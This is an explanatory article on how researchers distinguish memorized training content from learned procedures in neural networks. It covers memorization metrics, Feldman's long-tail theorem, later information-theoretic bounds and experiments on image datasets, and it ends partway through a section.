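# Telling Learned Skills Apart from Memorized Content Inside Neural Networks

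## What do memorization and skill mean in a neural network?

In machine learning, a model memorizes when it stores particular training examples, and it generalizes when it performs correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. A neural network can give a correct answer because it stored the answer or because it learned a procedure that produces it, and one correct output rarely shows which. Researchers have defined memorization in several incompatible ways, largely because they used the term for different purposes, such as explaining accuracy or protecting private data.

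### Training and generalization

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. An image classifier turns pixel values into a label such as "bird". A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are useless.

Training needs a collection of examples (the training data) and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero. The training loss is the average loss over the training data.

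The usual way to lower it is gradient descent. A computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and then moves each weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Training repeats this on batch after batch of examples, often making several passes, called epochs, through the whole dataset. Under this rule, any change that lowers the training loss will do, whether it helps the network learn a procedure or store an answer.

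To test whether a network has learned something that applies beyond its training examples, researchers hold back some examples as test data. The generalization gap is the difference between the network's performance on the training data and on the test data. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image and text classifiers typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data, but often only 50 to 80% on test data. The same algorithms can fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when every label has been replaced with a random one. No rule connects a photograph to a random label, so a network that fits such data must have stored the pairings.

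The gap is an average, though, so it does not identify which examples a network has stored. Many authors have equated memorization with overfitting, the stage of training at which performance on new data starts to get worse. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject that equation in their survey *SoK*, because storing certain examples can improve performance on new ones. They call the opposition between memorization and generalization somewhat artificial. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites mathematical work in which a single network stores facts and learns a rule at the same time.

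### Label memorization

Feldman's own definition concerns one labelled example and what happens in its absence. Train many networks on the full dataset and many more on the same dataset minus that example, then compare how often the two groups label it correctly:

mem = Pr[correct when trained with the example] − Pr[correct when trained without it]

Suppose the example is a photograph of a bittern half hidden in reeds, labeled "bird". If 95 of 100 networks trained with the photograph classify it correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do, then mem = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when its score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorized. A photograph of a pigeon on a pavement might score only 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the networks can learn to classify it from other pigeon photographs in the dataset. A low score can also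 mean that the networks fail to learn the example whether or not it is in their training data.

The calculation needs many networks because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. The score therefore describes a training algorithm and a dataset, and reveals little about any single finished model. Its average over the examples and over possible datasets equals the expected generalization gap, the older measure, but the individual scores also show which examples are responsible for the gap. Feldman uses the score to prove that the most accurate learner must memorize some labels when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data.

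Text usually has no labels, so for language models, researchers replace "correct label" with how well the model predicts the tokens of a passage. They call the result counterfactual memorization. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe it as a general version of Feldman's score. It requires a lot of computation. When Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, computed it for just 50 passages, they had to retrain a small language model 50 times for each random starting point. The score can also miss memorization of repeated text. If a poem occurs a thousand times in the training data, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so the score stays near zero even if the model can reproduce the poem.

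### Verbatim memorization

The second definition captures recitation, and applying it requires only one finished model and access to its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a training passage into a beginning (the prefix) and a continuation (the suffix). They give the model the prefix and take its most probable token at every step. The passage counts as memorized if the output matches the suffix exactly. In their example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the passage is memorized if the model outputs "555-6789" when given the first four words. In their experiments, the suffix was 50 tokens long, or about 25 English words.

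A model that fails to complete a passage may still have memorized it, because a longer prefix can bring out more memorized text. A model with six billion weights completed 33% of the passages in one sample when given 50 tokens of prefix, and 65% when given 450. (The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text; the estimate for the training data as a whole was at least 1%.) However, a long prefix does not make a model reproduce arbitrary text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that more context brings out more of a book only if the model has memorized more of it.

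A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorized it, because some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues tested the same passages on GPT-2, a family of models with different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them, and GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Tiwari and colleagues note that a model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" whatever documents it has seen. They calculate the ratio of a suffix's probability after its own prefix to its average probability after other prefixes from the training data. By this criterion, 55 to 90% of the passages that earlier tests had labelled as memorized in the largest OPT and Llama models they examined were just common text. The exact share is somewhat uncertain,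 because the ratio is a substitute for retraining and its correlation with the counterfactual score was 0.71 on the 50 passages where they computed both.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a language model from scratch, collected passages that it completed word for word, deleted those passages from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages followed patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage itself. When a stricter filter also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So a passage can pass the prefix test even if its own presence in the training data made no difference to whether the model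 could complete it.

### Unintended memorization

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a measurement in bits, an idea that comes from data compression. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can be used to compress it. A passage with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so text that the model predicts well gets a short code. A model that has stored a passage can compress it a great deal, but a model that is simply good at English can also compress it, though less.

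To take out the second effect, they bring in a reference model that stands for the general pattern of the data. In their experiments on real text it is a larger model with a much wider training set. Write R for the reference model, M for the model under study and H for the length of the shortest code that the available models allow:

unintended memorization of x = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)

If the reference model alone needs 40 bits for a passage, and the two models together need 10, then M holds 30 bits about that passage beyond what the general pattern explains. If M brings no saving, the amount is zero. Adding up such amounts on random data, where no pattern exists, gives an estimate of a model's capacity. (Older work on privacy used "unintended memorization" more narrowly, for secrets such as social security numbers that had no bearing on the model's task.)

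Morris and colleagues motivate the subtraction with a training example that consists of the question "What is 2^100?" and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Storing 31 random digits would take about 103 bits. But a reference model that can do the arithmetic needs almost no bits to encode these digits, so the unintended memorization is near zero.

The subtraction does not show how M got the answer. M might double 1 a hundred times, or it might recall a web page that lists powers of two. In both cases, the measure is near zero with a capable reference model and would be around 100 bits with one too weak to do the calculation. The measure depends on what one counts as the general pattern.

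### Why the measures disagree

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, applied several measures of memorization to the same training dynamics and got opposite results. They wrote a grammar for an artificial language and trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on strings from it, including three that differed in frequency. One measure, similar to the prefix test, counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold. By that measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. Another measure compared the model with one that had never been trained on the string. By that measure, the model memorized the rarest string first and the most frequent last. A frequent string shares most of its grammatical rules with other strings, so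 a model can predict it fairly well without training on it, and for many epochs including it in the training data improves the prediction little.

They make the same point with a thought experiment about people. An English speaker and a German speaker each learn a German paragraph by heart. Both recite it perfectly, but the English speaker has had to memorize more, since the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. Someone whose phone number is in the training data cares whether the model can recite it, while someone studying what the model has learned needs to know how much of a recitation had to be memorized.

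### Learned procedures

A learned procedure is a computation that a network applies to many inputs, including ones that were not in its training data. A skill, such as arithmetic or translation, uses one or more learned procedures. The standard evidence for a learned procedure is good performance on inputs held out of training. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. If a network trains on the sums of 3,000 pairs and then adds the other 7,000 correctly, a table of stored sums cannot explain those 7,000 answers.

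Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in a different survey also titled *SoK*, distinguish between storing a description of an algorithm, which a model can write out as a series of steps, and carrying out those steps while computing an output. A model could recite the rules of long division as stored content and still get divisions wrong because it hasn't learned the procedure. A learned procedure can also work on fewer inputs than it appears to, so some researchers train models on small numbers and test them on larger ones.

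### Three hard cases

A model has to learn that Paris is the capital of France from its training data, because nothing about France or capitals in general implies it. Yet a model that has learned this fact properly can use it in a quiz, a travel plan or a sentence in Portuguese, which looks more like a skill than like recitation. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts without memorizing, word for word, any document that contains them.

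Part of a model's flexibility in using a fact comes from training on other facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained a model on facts written only as plain statements, and the model could not produce any of them in an unfamiliar list format. Rewriting 1% of the facts as various kinds of requests raised success on the remaining facts to 12%, and rewriting 20% raised it to 74%, although the list format never appeared in training. Adding paraphrases in statement form barely helped. This suggests that the model stored each fact separately and learned a shared procedure for answering requests, and that it needed both to answer correctly.

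The combination is often fragile. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned about the world's capitals. Changing only the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on its stored answer by up to 80 percentage points. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different weights support the same fact in different tasks, so what seems to be one stored fact may be several partial copies. Content learned by rote can still be used flexibly later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorized pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, and further training then enabled them to handle meaningful prompts about those pairs.

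The multiplication table is also a hard case, because memorized content can be part of a skill. To work out 47 × 68 by the school method, one needs 7 × 8 = 56 and three other entries from the table, along with rules for shifting, carrying and adding. The method works for numbers of any length, but it relies on stored entries. Without the entry for 7 × 8, it would fail on 644 of the 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. Hartmann and colleagues discuss a criterion under which a model has an algorithm if it is right on every input. One-digit multiplication has only 100 inputs, so a model that had memorized the whole table would meet this criterion without calculating anything. An experimenter cannot tell a table from a calculation by behaviour alone unless some of the inputs were held back from training.

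A proof technique can also be memorized. Mathematical induction, for example, proves a claim for the number 1 and then shows that if the claim holds for any whole number, it also holds for the next. A student who has memorized this still has to decide what claim to prove and how to get from one number to the next. Similarly, when a language model applies induction to a new problem, the technique comes from its training data, but the finished proof may not be in that data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for this in simpler mathematics, where the most influential training documents often demonstrated a method and usually did not contain the answer. Models now solve open problems in mathematics, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to learned patterns and not necessarily to memorization. But if a technique appeared in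 only one paper, removing that paper from the training data could leave the model unable to produce a whole family of new proofs. The model's success on unseen inputs, a sign of a learned procedure, would then depend on a single document, a sign of label memorization.

### Why the difference matters for dangerous knowledge

Suppose a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, and its developer wants to remove that ability without making the model worse at chemistry. If the model memorized a recipe from a handful of documents, unlearning (changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities) might remove the recipe and leave its other knowledge intact. If the model can work out the recipe from general chemistry, deleting the recipe would do little because the model could derive it again, and deleting the chemistry would remove knowledge the developer wants to keep. Most real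 cases probably lie between these two, as with the multiplication table.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a training method that confines memorized passages to their own set of neurons, which makes them easier to remove. But according to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), recitation is hard to prevent because it relies on the same internal structure as general language modelling. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar overlap between the content that models absorb and their abilities for manipulating it. Liu and colleagues still recovered 40% of deleted passages from a model trained from scratch without them, a more drastic step than any edit to a finished model.

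Definitions can't settle whether a clean removal is possible, because that depends on how real networks work. If high accuracy requires stored examples, then removing stored content lowers accuracy even when the removal is precise. If stored content and learned procedures use different weights, or leave different traces in a model's answers, a developer can use that difference to decide what to target. It also matters which documents a dangerous ability came from and whether further training brings the ability back.

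## Why might accurate prediction require memorizing rare examples?

When data contain many rare kinds of examples, an algorithm that does not memorize them can be less accurate than one that does. Feldman proved this in 2019 for memorizing labels, and later theorems extend the result to memorizing whole training examples, including details that are useless for the task. The proofs' assumptions about the data fit a collection of unrelated facts much better than a subject with general rules.

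Before Feldman's theorem, learning theorists mostly treated memorization as something to suppress. They thought a good algorithm should ignore odd or mislabeled examples, accepting a few training errors in exchange for a simpler model (regularization). Some researchers had shown that fitting every label, including wrong ones, can be harmless. But other algorithms did just as well on the same problems without fitting every label, so these results did not explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training labels.

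### Feldman's argument

Feldman assumes that each class is a mixture of subpopulations whose frequencies have a long tail. For example, the class "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Some of these combinations are common, but the rare ones together make up a large share of bird photographs. Researchers have measured such long tails in SUN, a collection of photographs with labeled objects, both across object classes and within the classes "bus" and "person".

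He also assumes that an algorithm cannot work out the label of a rare subpopulation from the other subpopulations. Once it has one labeled example, it can classify the rest of that subpopulation much better.

The last assumption is that the algorithm does not know how common each subpopulation is. Let n be the number of training examples. A subpopulation with frequency 1/n contributes one training example on average, and learning its label raises the model's accuracy on future inputs by about 1/n. This gain is tiny, but a large dataset can contain thousands of such subpopulations. An outlier might have a frequency of 1/(100n), so learning its label raises accuracy by only about a hundredth as much.

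A training example may be a singleton, the only one from its subpopulation. It could represent a useful subpopulation or be an outlier, and nothing in the dataset shows which. An algorithm that does not memorize outliers will therefore miss useful subpopulations too. To get close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorize both kinds of singleton.

### What each unfitted singleton costs

To turn this into a theorem, Feldman draws a frequency for each subpopulation at random from a list of possible frequencies and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The labels are drawn separately, so a label gives no hint about a frequency. The algorithm may know the list, but it does not know which subpopulation got which frequency. Every algorithm then satisfies

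error ≥ optimum + τ₁ × (expected number of unfitted singletons)

Here the error is the expected share of mistakes on new inputs, and an unfitted singleton is one that the trained model labels incorrectly. The optimum is the lowest error any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data. It is usually above zero because some subpopulations have no training examples.

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. If a subpopulation has frequency α, the chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging α with these chances as weights gives

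τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies, and the factor n has cancelled. A model that mislabels a singleton also mislabels future inputs from the same subpopulation, and these make up a share τ₁ of all inputs on average. Better performance elsewhere cannot make up for the loss, because the optimal algorithm would have had that performance as well. The full theorem includes similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

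In this setting, the optimal algorithm repeats the observed label for every subpopulation in the training data and gives the most likely label for the rest. It does not need the list of frequencies.

### Two numerical cases

Suppose that one subpopulation in ten has frequency 1/n and the other nine have frequency 1/(100n). For large n, (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is about 0.368 for the more common kind and 0.990 for the outliers. So

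numerator ≈ (0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.990) / n² ≈ 0.0369/n²

denominator ≈ (0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.990) / n ≈ 0.0457/n

and τ₁ is about 0.81/n. Although 90% of the subpopulations are outliers, a singleton is worth nearly as much as if it were certain to come from a useful subpopulation.

With n = 1,000, the frequencies add up to 1 if there are about 9,170 subpopulations. A typical training set then has about 420 singletons, of which 340 come from useful subpopulations and 80 from outliers. Most outliers never appear. A model that gets all 420 wrong has an error about 34 percentage points above the optimum. The 80 outliers account for less than a tenth of a point of this, so an algorithm that could identify them could skip memorizing them with little loss of accuracy.

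The loss in accuracy from not memorizing rare examples depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Feldman proves that if all the rare subpopulations have frequencies of at most 1/(2n²) and the others are well above 1/n, then ignoring every singleton, meaning every example that is the only one from its subpopulation in the dataset, adds at most 1/n to the error, even if singletons make up much of the dataset.

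His more realistic case uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples. The most common subpopulation supplies about 9% of the data, the one at rank 4,400 has a frequency close to 1/n, and the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/n. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and each one the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error.

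For ten equally common classes, Feldman gives the total extra error as about 7%, on top of an optimum of about 15%. The product 0.17 × 0.47 is slightly higher, at 8%, probably because it doesn't account for guessing. A model that has not stored a label can still guess it, and with ten classes a random guess is right a tenth of the time, which leaves 0.9 × 8% = 7.2%. Feldman's figure of 4% for two classes fits this explanation, since a random guess would then be right half the time.

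### Wrong labels, similar images and privacy

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. Suppose that each label in a ten-class dataset has a 20% chance of having been replaced by a random one, and that the dataset contains a single photograph of a bittern in reeds, labeled "frog". If the other photographs give no clue to the right label, "frog" is still correct with probability 0.82, against 0.02 for any other class. Fitting the label is therefore the best choice, even though it happens to be wrong. Feldman shows that not fitting a singleton raises the expected error by τ₁ times the margin between the probabilities of the observed label and the next most likely one, here 0.80. In a subpopulation with many examples, the other labels would reveal the error, and memorizing the wrong label could only reduce accuracy.

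The analysis so far treats each subpopulation as a single point that can occur again. Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so fitting one helps only if it changes the predictions for similar ones. Changing a trained model's outputs on only the training photographs would barely affect its accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore adds an assumption, called coupling, that the model's prediction on a singleton tends to match its prediction on a random member of the same subpopulation. If the two distributions of predictions differ by at most 1 − λ, each unfitted singleton adds λτ₁ to the expected error.

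Coupling is easy to prove for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to each other than to anything else, then λ = 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. For deep networks he argues only by analogy, because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier. Experiments are needed to check whether real networks gain accuracy from the labels they memorize.

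The theorem also implies that protecting privacy limits accuracy on singletons. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example barely changes the probability of any output. In one common form, the change can raise or lower that probability by at most a factor of e^ε. With ten equally likely labels and e^ε = 6, training on a singleton can raise the chance of predicting its label from 10% to at most 60%, so a private algorithm must get at least 40% of such singletons wrong on average.

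Feldman calculates how much privacy increases error when the data has 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 training examples, the lowest achievable error is 1.8%, and privacy adds about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is 11.3%, and privacy adds about 3.5 points. If a dataset contains 50,000 examples from one group of people and 10,000 from another, the same privacy setting reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Any other method that limits memorization to the same degree, such as compressing the model, has the same effect.

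### From labels to whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which every sufficiently accurate algorithm has to encode almost everything about many of its training examples, not just their labels. A photograph or a page of text holds far more information than its label, which takes about 3.3 bits to store when there are ten classes. The result holds for any type of model.

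One task is a stripped-down version of predicting the next word:

1. For each subpopulation, flip a fair coin d times to make a hidden reference string of d bits.
2. To make a training example, pick a subpopulation and a random length. Copy that many bits from the start of the reference string. The label is the next bit.
3. Flip each copied bit, and the label, with some small probability.
4. To test the model, make a new example in the same way, show the model the name of the subpopulation and the copied bits, and ask for the next bit.

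Suppose that subpopulation 17 has the reference string 10110100, and that its only training example is 10110 with the label 1, with no bits flipped. If the test example is 101, the model should answer 1, the fourth bit of the training example. If the test example is 101101, the answer is the seventh bit of the reference string, which the training example did not include, so the model can only guess.

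The test could ask about any position. Each bit of the reference string came from a separate coin flip, so no bit helps to predict another. If a model drops the fourth bit from its record, then it has to guess whenever a test asks for the fourth bit. The only way to stay close to the optimum is to keep nearly the whole example. For a singleton and no flipped bits, Brown and colleagues prove that

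stored information ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2e)) bits

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example with its label, e is the amount by which the error on singletons exceeds the optimum, and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If e is 0.01, then h(0.02) is about 0.14, and the model has to hold at least 86% of the example. As e approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. With equal numbers of subpopulations and training examples, and all subpopulations equally common, about 37% of the subpopulations have a singleton, so a large part of the dataset ends up in the model.

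Some of this information is irrelevant because of the flipped bits. With only one example, an algorithm cannot tell a flipped bit from a faithful one, so it has to keep both. Brown and colleagues measure what someone who already knows all the reference strings can learn about the training data from the model. The reference strings have the same role here as the reference model in the definition of unintended memorization. If 10% of the bits are flipped, nearly half of the information that a near-optimal model holds about a singleton (0.47 bits for every bit of its length) concerns which bits were flipped and has no bearing on future examples.

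The other main task is closer to labeling images. Each cluster of strings has a small random set of positions where all its members agree, and all other bits are random. The model has to name the cluster that a new string belongs to. A single example does not show which positions matter. Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate model must hold a constant fraction of all the bits in the dataset, most of which are irrelevant. For this task, they only conjecture that it must hold nearly all the bits of the singletons.

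They also trained small classifiers on 500 such strings of 1,000 bits, with only about 17% of the positions fixed in each cluster. An attacker who could query the trained model and knew the name of a cluster with a singleton tried to reconstruct the training string. The better of two simple attacks recovered every bit from a logistic regression model and about 98% from a neural network with one hidden layer. In one training run, the network stored the examples before it could use them to classify new ones. An attack could already recover almost 90% of the bits while the network still misclassified nearly all new members of those clusters.

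### What happens with more than one example

The proofs by Brown and colleagues apply only to singletons. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) asked how much an accurate model must store when it has several examples from the same cluster. In their basic task, an algorithm gets n examples from one cluster, each with d features, and must distinguish new members of the cluster from unrelated points.

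In the Gaussian version, the cluster has a hidden center. Each feature of an example is the center's value multiplied by a small number λ, plus random noise. Two members of the cluster are therefore only weakly correlated in any one feature (the correlation is λ²), so a classifier has to add up the evidence from many features. λ is chosen so that a single example is enough for accurate classification, which requires λ to be a constant times d^(−1/4), where d is the number of features.

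The proof uses a basic fact of information theory, the data processing inequality: processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. The model has access to a future test example only through the training examples, so it cannot hold more information about the test example than about them. A strong data processing inequality also states how much is lost on the way. For some number r below 1,

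information about a test example ≤ r × information about the training examples

To classify test examples with 10% error, a model needs at least about 2.5 bits of information about each. It must therefore hold at least 2.5/r bits about its training examples. With one Gaussian example, r is λ⁴, which is proportional to 1/d, so this minimum is proportional to d. Some of the stored information may describe the center of the cluster, which the model is supposed to learn. A further inequality limits that part, and the rest is called excess memorization.

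The results for three tasks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Task | What the members of a cluster share | Excess memorization with n examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters | A hidden center, obscured by noise | d/n |
| Boolean clusters | Each bit matches a hidden string slightly more than half the time | d/n up to about √d examples, and almost nothing beyond about √d × log d |
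| Sparse Boolean clusters | About √d fixed bits, with the rest random | d/4ⁿ, for n up to a small multiple of log d |

Simple algorithms come close to these limits, although for Gaussian clusters Feldman and colleagues showed this only for up to about √d examples. Averaging several Gaussian examples cancels some of the noise, so each feature of the average is more informative and the model can store fewer features. In the sparse task, the memory needed falls much faster as examples are added, because any bit that differs between two members of a cluster cannot be one of the fixed bits, so the algorithm can discard it. With a million features and five examples, the formulas give about 200,000 bits for the Gaussian task and about 1,000 for the sparse one.

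When data has many clusters, the memorization requirements of the clusters add up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common clusters and 6,900 training examples. Only about seven clusters will have a singleton, so the earlier theorem implies very little memorization. The new theorem still requires on the order of d/7 bits for a typical Gaussian cluster, or about 140d bits in total. If d is 1,000, that is only about 2% of the dataset's 6.9 million features, so the need to memorize remains but is much weaker than with singletons.

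### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that rare labels are unpredictable is the easiest to doubt. Modern networks often start from features learned on other data, and these might place a bittern close to herons and other birds. If a network would label the photograph correctly 95% of the time without having trained on it, the photograph's memorization score cannot exceed 0.05. Feldman's bound still holds because it concerns whether the model fits the example, but the model can fit it without memorizing it.

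A network that has learned to add does not need to memorize sums, even though each may appear only once in the training data. But it can predict a phone number or the date of a minor battle only by memorizing it, because such facts don't follow from general knowledge. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect networks to memorize arbitrary facts and exceptions, and almost no reason to expect them to memorize examples they can work out with a learned procedure.

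A simple rule for the labels removes the need to memorize them only if the learning algorithm can find the rule. Feldman points out that a short program can generate labels that look random to every efficient algorithm, so such an algorithm would have to memorize them. Whether a dataset requires memorization can therefore change as learning algorithms improve.

Good features also weaken the results on whole examples. The Gaussian bound is proportional to (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n), so it falls quickly as members of a cluster become more alike. If λ were 0.5, the bound for a single example and 10% error would be about 30 bits, whether the example had a thousand features or a billion. The very large requirements come from clusters whose members barely resemble each other, which Feldman and colleagues produced by their choice of λ.

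More data helps only if it eventually stops adding new subpopulations. In the Zipf case, with the number of subpopulations fixed at 50,000, Feldman's formula gives an extra error of 8% for a model that gets every singleton wrong. This falls to 3.6% with ten times as much data and to about 0.001% with a hundred times as much. But larger datasets usually also contain new subpopulations. If the numbers of subpopulations and examples both grow a thousandfold, the extra error is still about 5%.

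More data can also make the model smaller. In the cluster-labeling task of Brown and colleagues, an algorithm with about log d examples from a cluster can work out which positions are fixed. It then needs to keep only a few of those positions and can discard everything else about the examples.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that theories like Feldman's don't distinguish between two kinds of difficult example: valid rare cases, such as a lobster that is hard to make out against a cluttered background, and errors, such as a crab labeled "lobster". A model should learn from the rare cases, but the errors should be corrected. They argue that treating the two alike leads developers to discard valid rare cases or preserve mistakes.

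This is a fair criticism of how people might apply the theorem, but it does not refute the theorem. Feldman's result holds when the algorithm has no information that could separate the two kinds of example. A developer who checks labels by hand, or who knows from another source how common each subpopulation is, has such information and can avoid some memorization. Li and colleagues also cite diagnostic tests, such as measuring how much separately trained models disagree about an example. These tests can help only if real rare examples differ from errors in some way that Feldman's model leaves out, which seems plausible for photographs.

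They also question whether the results of Brown and colleagues carry over from singletons to ordinary datasets, where groups often have several members. The 2025 bounds partly answer this question. Another gap remains because Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. They acknowledge that this is a large simplification for language and images, but they expect weaker versions of their theorems to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and useless details and the algorithm cannot tell which is which.

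### Verbatim recall in language models

In the next-bit task, a near-optimal model can come close to reciting its training data. Given only the name of a subpopulation, it would usually predict the first bit of the training example from that subpopulation. If one added each answer to the input and asked again, the model would reproduce most of the example, including the flipped bits. This works because the bits are random, so the model can predict them only by memorizing them. These theorems don't show that language models must also be able to recite their training data, because a model can guess many of the words in a real document without memorizing them.

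Feldman and colleagues argue that their tasks resemble part of what a language model does, because the model sorts contexts by which token comes next, it represents similar contexts by nearby points, and many groups of similar contexts are rare. But they offer this resemblance as motivation and have not proved that real text behaves like a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The theorems also don't give the number of bits a particular language model needs to hold about a particular page.

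The bounds also concern how much information a model's weights contain about the training data, not whether the model can recite it. The weights might determine a training passage almost completely even if no practical prompt would make the model produce it. Brown and colleagues recovered strings from small classifiers but left open how far efficient recovery is possible in general. A model can also recite a passage that the theorems don't require it to store. For example, a license notice that occurs a thousand times in the training data is not a singleton, but memorizing its exact wording may be an easy way to lower the training loss.

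The theorems apply only to models whose accuracy is close to the best possible given their training data, and nobody knows how close current language models are to that limit. A developer can also accept lower accuracy on rare cases. For example, a model that is allowed to get questions about an obscure person wrong can do so without storing that person's address.

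## Do real networks benefit from the examples they memorize?

Real networks gain accuracy from examples they memorize, but the measured gains range from under one percentage point to a few points. The clearest evidence comes from single training images that let a network recognize one similar test image. Networks trained not to memorize lose much more accuracy, but the methods that prevent memorization also interfere with learning general patterns, so this loss probably overstates the benefit of memorization.

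### Estimating memorization from random subsets

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the first experiments to test whether Feldman's theorem applies to deep networks and real photographs. They used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

They needed a memorization score for every training image. Calculating the scores directly would mean training a new set of networks without each image in turn. Keeping the typical error to 0.1 would take about 1/0.1² = 100 networks per image, or 5 million training runs for CIFAR-100 alone.

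Instead, they trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Any given image is then in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so one collection of networks supplies both groups for every image at once. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other datasets. For each ImageNet photograph, they could compare about 1,400 networks that had trained on it with about 600 that had not. With t networks, the typical error of a score is at most about

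√(1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t))

which is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.035 for the other two.

This shortcut measures a slightly different quantity from the original score. Suppose two training photographs are nearly identical, and a network that trains on either one can classify both. If only one is removed, the network can still classify it, so its original score is close to zero. In the random subsets that omit one photograph, the other is also missing about 30% of the time, so the new score is about 0.3. The method therefore detects members of very small groups as well as singletons.

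The scores look sensible to people. Images with scores near 0 are typical of their class, while those near 1 are unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Networks with other designs memorize largely the same images.

### What happens when the memorized images are removed

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed them and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6 points.

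The 0.8-point difference is in the direction the theory predicts but supports it only weakly. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and contribute nothing individually. But a random 32% of the dataset contains only about a third of the memorized images. If only those images mattered, and their contributions added up, removing a random set would cause a loss of about 1.1 points. The actual loss of 2.6 points suggests that the ordinary images also contribute a lot as a group.

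The gap may also understate the value of useful rare examples, because the removed set included mislabeled images and outliers, and removing those should not hurt accuracy and might even improve it. On the other hand, removing a third of a dataset also removes examples outside its tail. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) repeated this kind of test with a neural network and a simpler linear classifier. As more memorized examples were removed, the network's advantage over the linear classifier shrank slightly, as expected if part of that advantage came from fitting the tail. But at high removal rates both models got much worse, because common subpopulations were losing examples too.

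Removing an image from the training set also does not isolate the effect of memorizing its label, because the network loses whatever the image would have taught it about edges, textures and shapes in general. To show that memorization itself is useful, one needs to check which test images the network becomes less accurate on.

### Single images that matter for a single test image

If a network memorizes the only training photograph of a bittern in reeds, the benefit should appear on test photographs of bitterns in reeds and almost nowhere else. Feldman and Zhang looked for such links by computing, for every training image and every test image of the same class,

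influence = Pr[test image correct when trained with the training image] − Pr[test image correct when trained without it]

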